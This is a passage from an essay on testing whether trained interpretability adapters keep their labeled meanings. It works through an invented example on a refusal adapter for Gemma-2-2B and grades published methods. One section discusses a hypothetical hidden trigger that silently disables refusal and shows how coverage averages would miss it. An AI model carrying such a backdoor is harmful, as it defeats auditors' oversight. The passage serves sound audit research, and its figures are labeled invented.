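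The test passages also have to distinguish a label from other labels that could fit the same data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for every doctor could represent "doctor" or "male", and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. For the same reason, the passages for a refusal component should include short apologies that refuse nothing.

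Causal tests can also mislead. Removing a correctly labeled component may change nothing because another part of the network then performs the same function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it also lets several incompatible explanations pass the same causal test. The engineers should therefore amplify components as well as remove them, and copy a component's value from one prompt to another. If a component is correctly labeled "refusal", copying its value from a request for a bomb recipe to a request for a cake recipe should make the model more likely to refuse the cake request.

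### A rank-16 adapter from counts to verdict

Suppose the engineers build a rank-16 adapter for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each of the 16 columns starts as a single SAE direction with its own label, whereas SAILS blends features. They train five adapters this way and five from random columns of the same length. The numbers that follow are invented.

For each column, the original model writes 100 short texts, half with a push along that column and half with a push along some other column. A judge model reads the column's label and guesses which half each text belongs to. Both halves get a push because pushes damage the text, and the judge could otherwise tell the halves apart by the damage alone. A label passes if the judge gets at least 70 texts right, which random guessing would do about once in 25,000 tries. The starting point was interpretable by this test, since 15 of the 16 labels pass,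 compared with 2 of the 16 descriptions the engineers get for random directions.

In the first trained adapter, 9 of the 16 columns stayed within 30° of where they started, which was the limit the engineers set. In the adapters with random starts, an average of 8 columns stayed that close. So the named columns stayed close to where they started mostly for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

A describer who hasn't seen the old labels writes a description of each trained column, and 12 of the 16 descriptions pass the 70-text test. A judge then pairs the 16 descriptions with the 16 old labels, using each label once. The judge gets seven pairs right, all among the 12 descriptions that passed. Random pairing would get one right on average, however many columns there are. With 16 columns, it would get four or more right about 2% of the time, and seven or more about once in 12,000 tries.

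Six of those 7 columns are among the 9 that stayed within 30°. The other 3 of the 9 lost their old meaning, and one column that moved more than 30° kept its old meaning.

A looser matching rule would have made the result uninformative. If the judge could match a description with any of the 16 labels and wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, each description would have a 56% chance of matching at least one label, and about 9 of the 16 descriptions would match by chance. With all 16,384 labels of an SAE to choose from, a match would be practically certain. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point about probing, where some features in a very large dictionary are bound to correlate with a concept by chance.

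The engineers then repeat the description test on the controls. In twenty rotated copies of the adapter, between 4 and 9 columns get accurate descriptions, fewer than the adapter's 12. Across the five named starts, the counts are 12, 11, 13, 10 and 12, an average of 11.6. Across the five random starts, they are 8, 9, 7, 9 and 8, an average of 8.2. The named start added only about three readable columns, so most of the readable columns would probably have been readable without it.

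**Causes.** The engineers write down one prediction for each of the 7 surviving labels. For "refusal", they predict that removing the component will lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 5 percentage points and barely change answers to harmless requests. Five of the 7 predictions hold. As a baseline, they also test each prediction on the 15 other columns, where 11 of 105 tests succeed. At that rate, about 0.7 of the 7 predictions would hold by chance.

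**Coverage.** The original model refuses 260 of 500 harmful requests, and the model with the adapter refuses 480, a gain of 220. Keeping only the 5 verified components gives 348 refusals, which is 88 more than the original model, or 40% of the gain. Removing only those 5 gives 436 refusals, a loss of 44, or 20% of the gain. The two percentages differ because the other components can partly compensate for the verified ones, so a report should give both. For comparison, the engineers also keep 20 random sets of five columns, each of which adds between 31 and 74 refusals.

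Five of the adapter's 16 components do what their original labels predict, and they account for 20% to 40% of the added refusals, so the engineers can't say that the adapter consists of ethics and refusal. If they had claimed 80% coverage beforehand, this result would have refuted the claim. They should also report how the other four named starts came out. The result would apply to the method if each had between 4 and 6 verified components, but only to this adapter if the numbers ranged from 0 to 9.

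### What the published evidence supports

The table below checks the main published cases against the same claims. Each grade reflects the available evidence, so a model with a low grade might well pass a stronger test if someone ran it.

| Case | Strongest claim supported | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAILS (Wang and colleagues) | Start, in part | The intervention changed 50 features of the original model together and tested none of the blended columns |
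| Fuzzy sets under ANFIS (Pekaslan and colleagues) | Start | After training, "medium" was a different curve for each input |
| Prompts held near irrelevant text (Khashabi and colleagues) | Distance | Nearly all the words survived, but they described the wrong task |
| SAE-FT (Morelli and colleagues) | Distance | Most active features stayed the same, but nobody removed one from the final model |
| ProCon (Du and colleagues) | Distance | The refusal direction turned less, but nobody tested its effect after training |
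| Audio filters in LEAF (Anderson and colleagues) | Labels, by design | Every filter has a readable frequency band, even after a random start |
| Promoter rules (Towell and Shavlik) | Labels, for two terms | The extracted rules still concern the "minus-10" and "minus-35" regions, but "conformation" disappeared |
| Joint CBM on 3dshapes with λ = 0.01 (Parisini and colleagues) | Labels | Concept accuracy was perfect, but the true concept values made the answers much worse |
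| Frozen dictionary (Ferrao and colleagues) | Causes, in part | Removing the style features hurt the model, but nobody tested whether each feature did what its label predicts |
| Model adapted to a frozen SAE (Chen, Engels and Tegmark) | Causes, for four features | Amplifying each feature made text on its subject more likely |
| Leaky CBM trained with interventions (Espinosa Zarlenga) | Causes | Correct concept values improved the answers, but the concepts' share of the output is unknown |
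| Independently trained CBM with yes-or-no concepts (Parisini and colleagues) | Coverage, 100% | The prediction uses nothing except the concepts |

Every case graded "causes" or "coverage" restricted training in some way. Among the systems that trained their interpretable parts freely, the highest grade was "labels", which went to the audio filters, whose design keeps them readable, and to a small network from the early 1990s.

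Even the last row has a weakness. Saliency maps from Margeloiu and colleagues show that the "wing pattern" unit of an independently trained CBM responded to the whole bird, so its label may be right only for birds like those in the training data.

### Partial and complete explanations

Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable if people can trace each output to the concept values alone. By that definition, any leakage counts against the model, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga accepts partial explanations. Stating what share of the output is explained accommodates both views, since the first requires 100% and the second accepts less.

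However, a share is an average over some set of prompts, so it can hide rare behavior. Suppose the labeled components account for 99% of refusals, but an unlabeled component switches refusal off whenever a certain phrase appears, in one prompt out of 10,000. The measured share would still be about 99%. An auditor worried about hidden triggers gets almost no reassurance from that figure and would have to measure coverage on the triggered behavior itself, which requires knowing the trigger. Non-leaky designs avoid this problem.

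The hidden trigger matters less to someone who only wants the model to refuse more often. The same adapter can be interpretable enough for one purpose but not for another, so it is better to report what share of it is interpretable than to give a yes or no.

### Whether thresholds can be general

People who choose thresholds after seeing the results can make almost any adapter pass, which is the argument for fixed thresholds. But how demanding a given threshold is depends on the model and the test. An overlap of 10% between the old and new subspaces is about fourteen times the chance level for a rank-16 adapter in Gemma-2-2B, but below chance for an adapter of the same rank in a layer with 128 dimensions. A pass mark of 70 texts out of 100 is hard to reach if the wrong texts are similar to the right ones and easy if they are about unrelated subjects.

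Researchers who have proposed tests mostly avoid universal cutoffs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend interpreting the gap between an SAE and its random baselines separately for each metric, not as a single pass or fail. Parisini and colleagues say that one CBM leaks more than another if it scores clearly higher on both of their leakage measures, or higher on one and about the same on the other. If each model scores higher on a different measure, their criterion doesn't rank them.

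*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise holds that no choice of target and error measure is right for every purpose. Researchers can still choose a target that favors their preferred explanation, but they have to report the choice.

The best compromise is probably to standardize the procedure and let the thresholds vary by use. Everyone would run the controls, use several seeds and state their thresholds before training. An engineer who wants a rough steering tool could require 20% coverage, and a hospital could require 100%. The only result required of every model would be beating the controls, which is a low standard.

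### What a relabeled model owes to its start

If new descriptions of all the columns, written after training, pass every test, a user has no reason to care how the columns were initialized. It matters to anyone who recommends the method, because they are claiming that the interpretable start produced the interpretable result. In the invented example, the interpretable start accounted for about 3 interpretable columns out of 12, and estimating this required the adapters with random starts.

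A further control would test whether the readable columns themselves contribute anything. The engineers could randomly rotate the same 16 directions within their subspace, which would preserve the starting subspace but leave no column that a person can read. The control needs an optimizer such as Adam, because plain gradient descent would learn the same function from both starts when A begins at zero. If the rotated starts led to as many accurate descriptions as the readable ones, the readable columns would have added nothing, though the choice of subspace might still have helped.

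The starting labels are still useful as guesses, because testing whether "refusal" fits a column takes less work than finding a description from scratch. A guess that passes the tests is as good as a new description, but some columns will probably match none of the labels, as with 9 of the 16 in the example.

### Whether anyone can test these claims

Espinosa Zarlenga's most general complaint about the literature on leakage is that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without defining "interpretable", so nobody can measure or refute the claim. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to people who call a trained adapter interpretable because of how it was initialized. It is a reason to make a narrower claim, such as one about causes or coverage, test it, and accept the result.

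Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four families of methods (attention maps, probes, concept bottlenecks and SAEs) meets all three criteria. They rate concept bottlenecks as falsifiable and possibly reproducible but not predictive, and SAEs as not reproducible but possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive. These ratings are judgments, not experimental results, but they suggest which parts of the proposed standard would be hardest to satisfy. Stating which results would refute the five claims makes them falsifiable, and using several seeds tests whether they are reproducible. Predicting what a component will do is much harder on a new kind of input than on inputs like those already studied. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE feature for refusal, found in chat data, that failed to generalize to ordinary web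 text.

More than one claim can also pass every test. If the labels "refusal" and "short apology" both predict everything the engineers have observed, repeating the same tests won't show which is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. For an adapter, this would mean giving a column both labels until somebody finds a prompt on which they predict different answers.

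### Whether people benefit

None of the five claims guarantees that an explanation helps anyone. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. Their CBMs had only six concepts each, and they trained the concept detector and the final predictor independently, so by the standard above the explanations were about as complete as they can be. In the first study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. Some worked without the model, and the others saw its answer alone, its answer with concepts such as "time pressure", or its answer with concepts they could change.

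People working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right 81% of the time, and both groups that saw concepts reached 83%, which was not significantly better than seeing the answer alone. The concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer, though this difference was barely significant. Bogani and colleagues also ran a second study, on telling two species of sparrow apart. They conclude from both studies that concepts help only if people find the task difficult, can easily recognize the concepts and actively use the option to change them.

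How people use that option is harder to interpret. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants changed fewer concepts over time. The paper takes this as a sign that they had learned how the model behaves and needed to check it less, though it can't entirely rule out that they lost interest. But non-experts changed concepts more often when the model predicted them badly, which people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to do.
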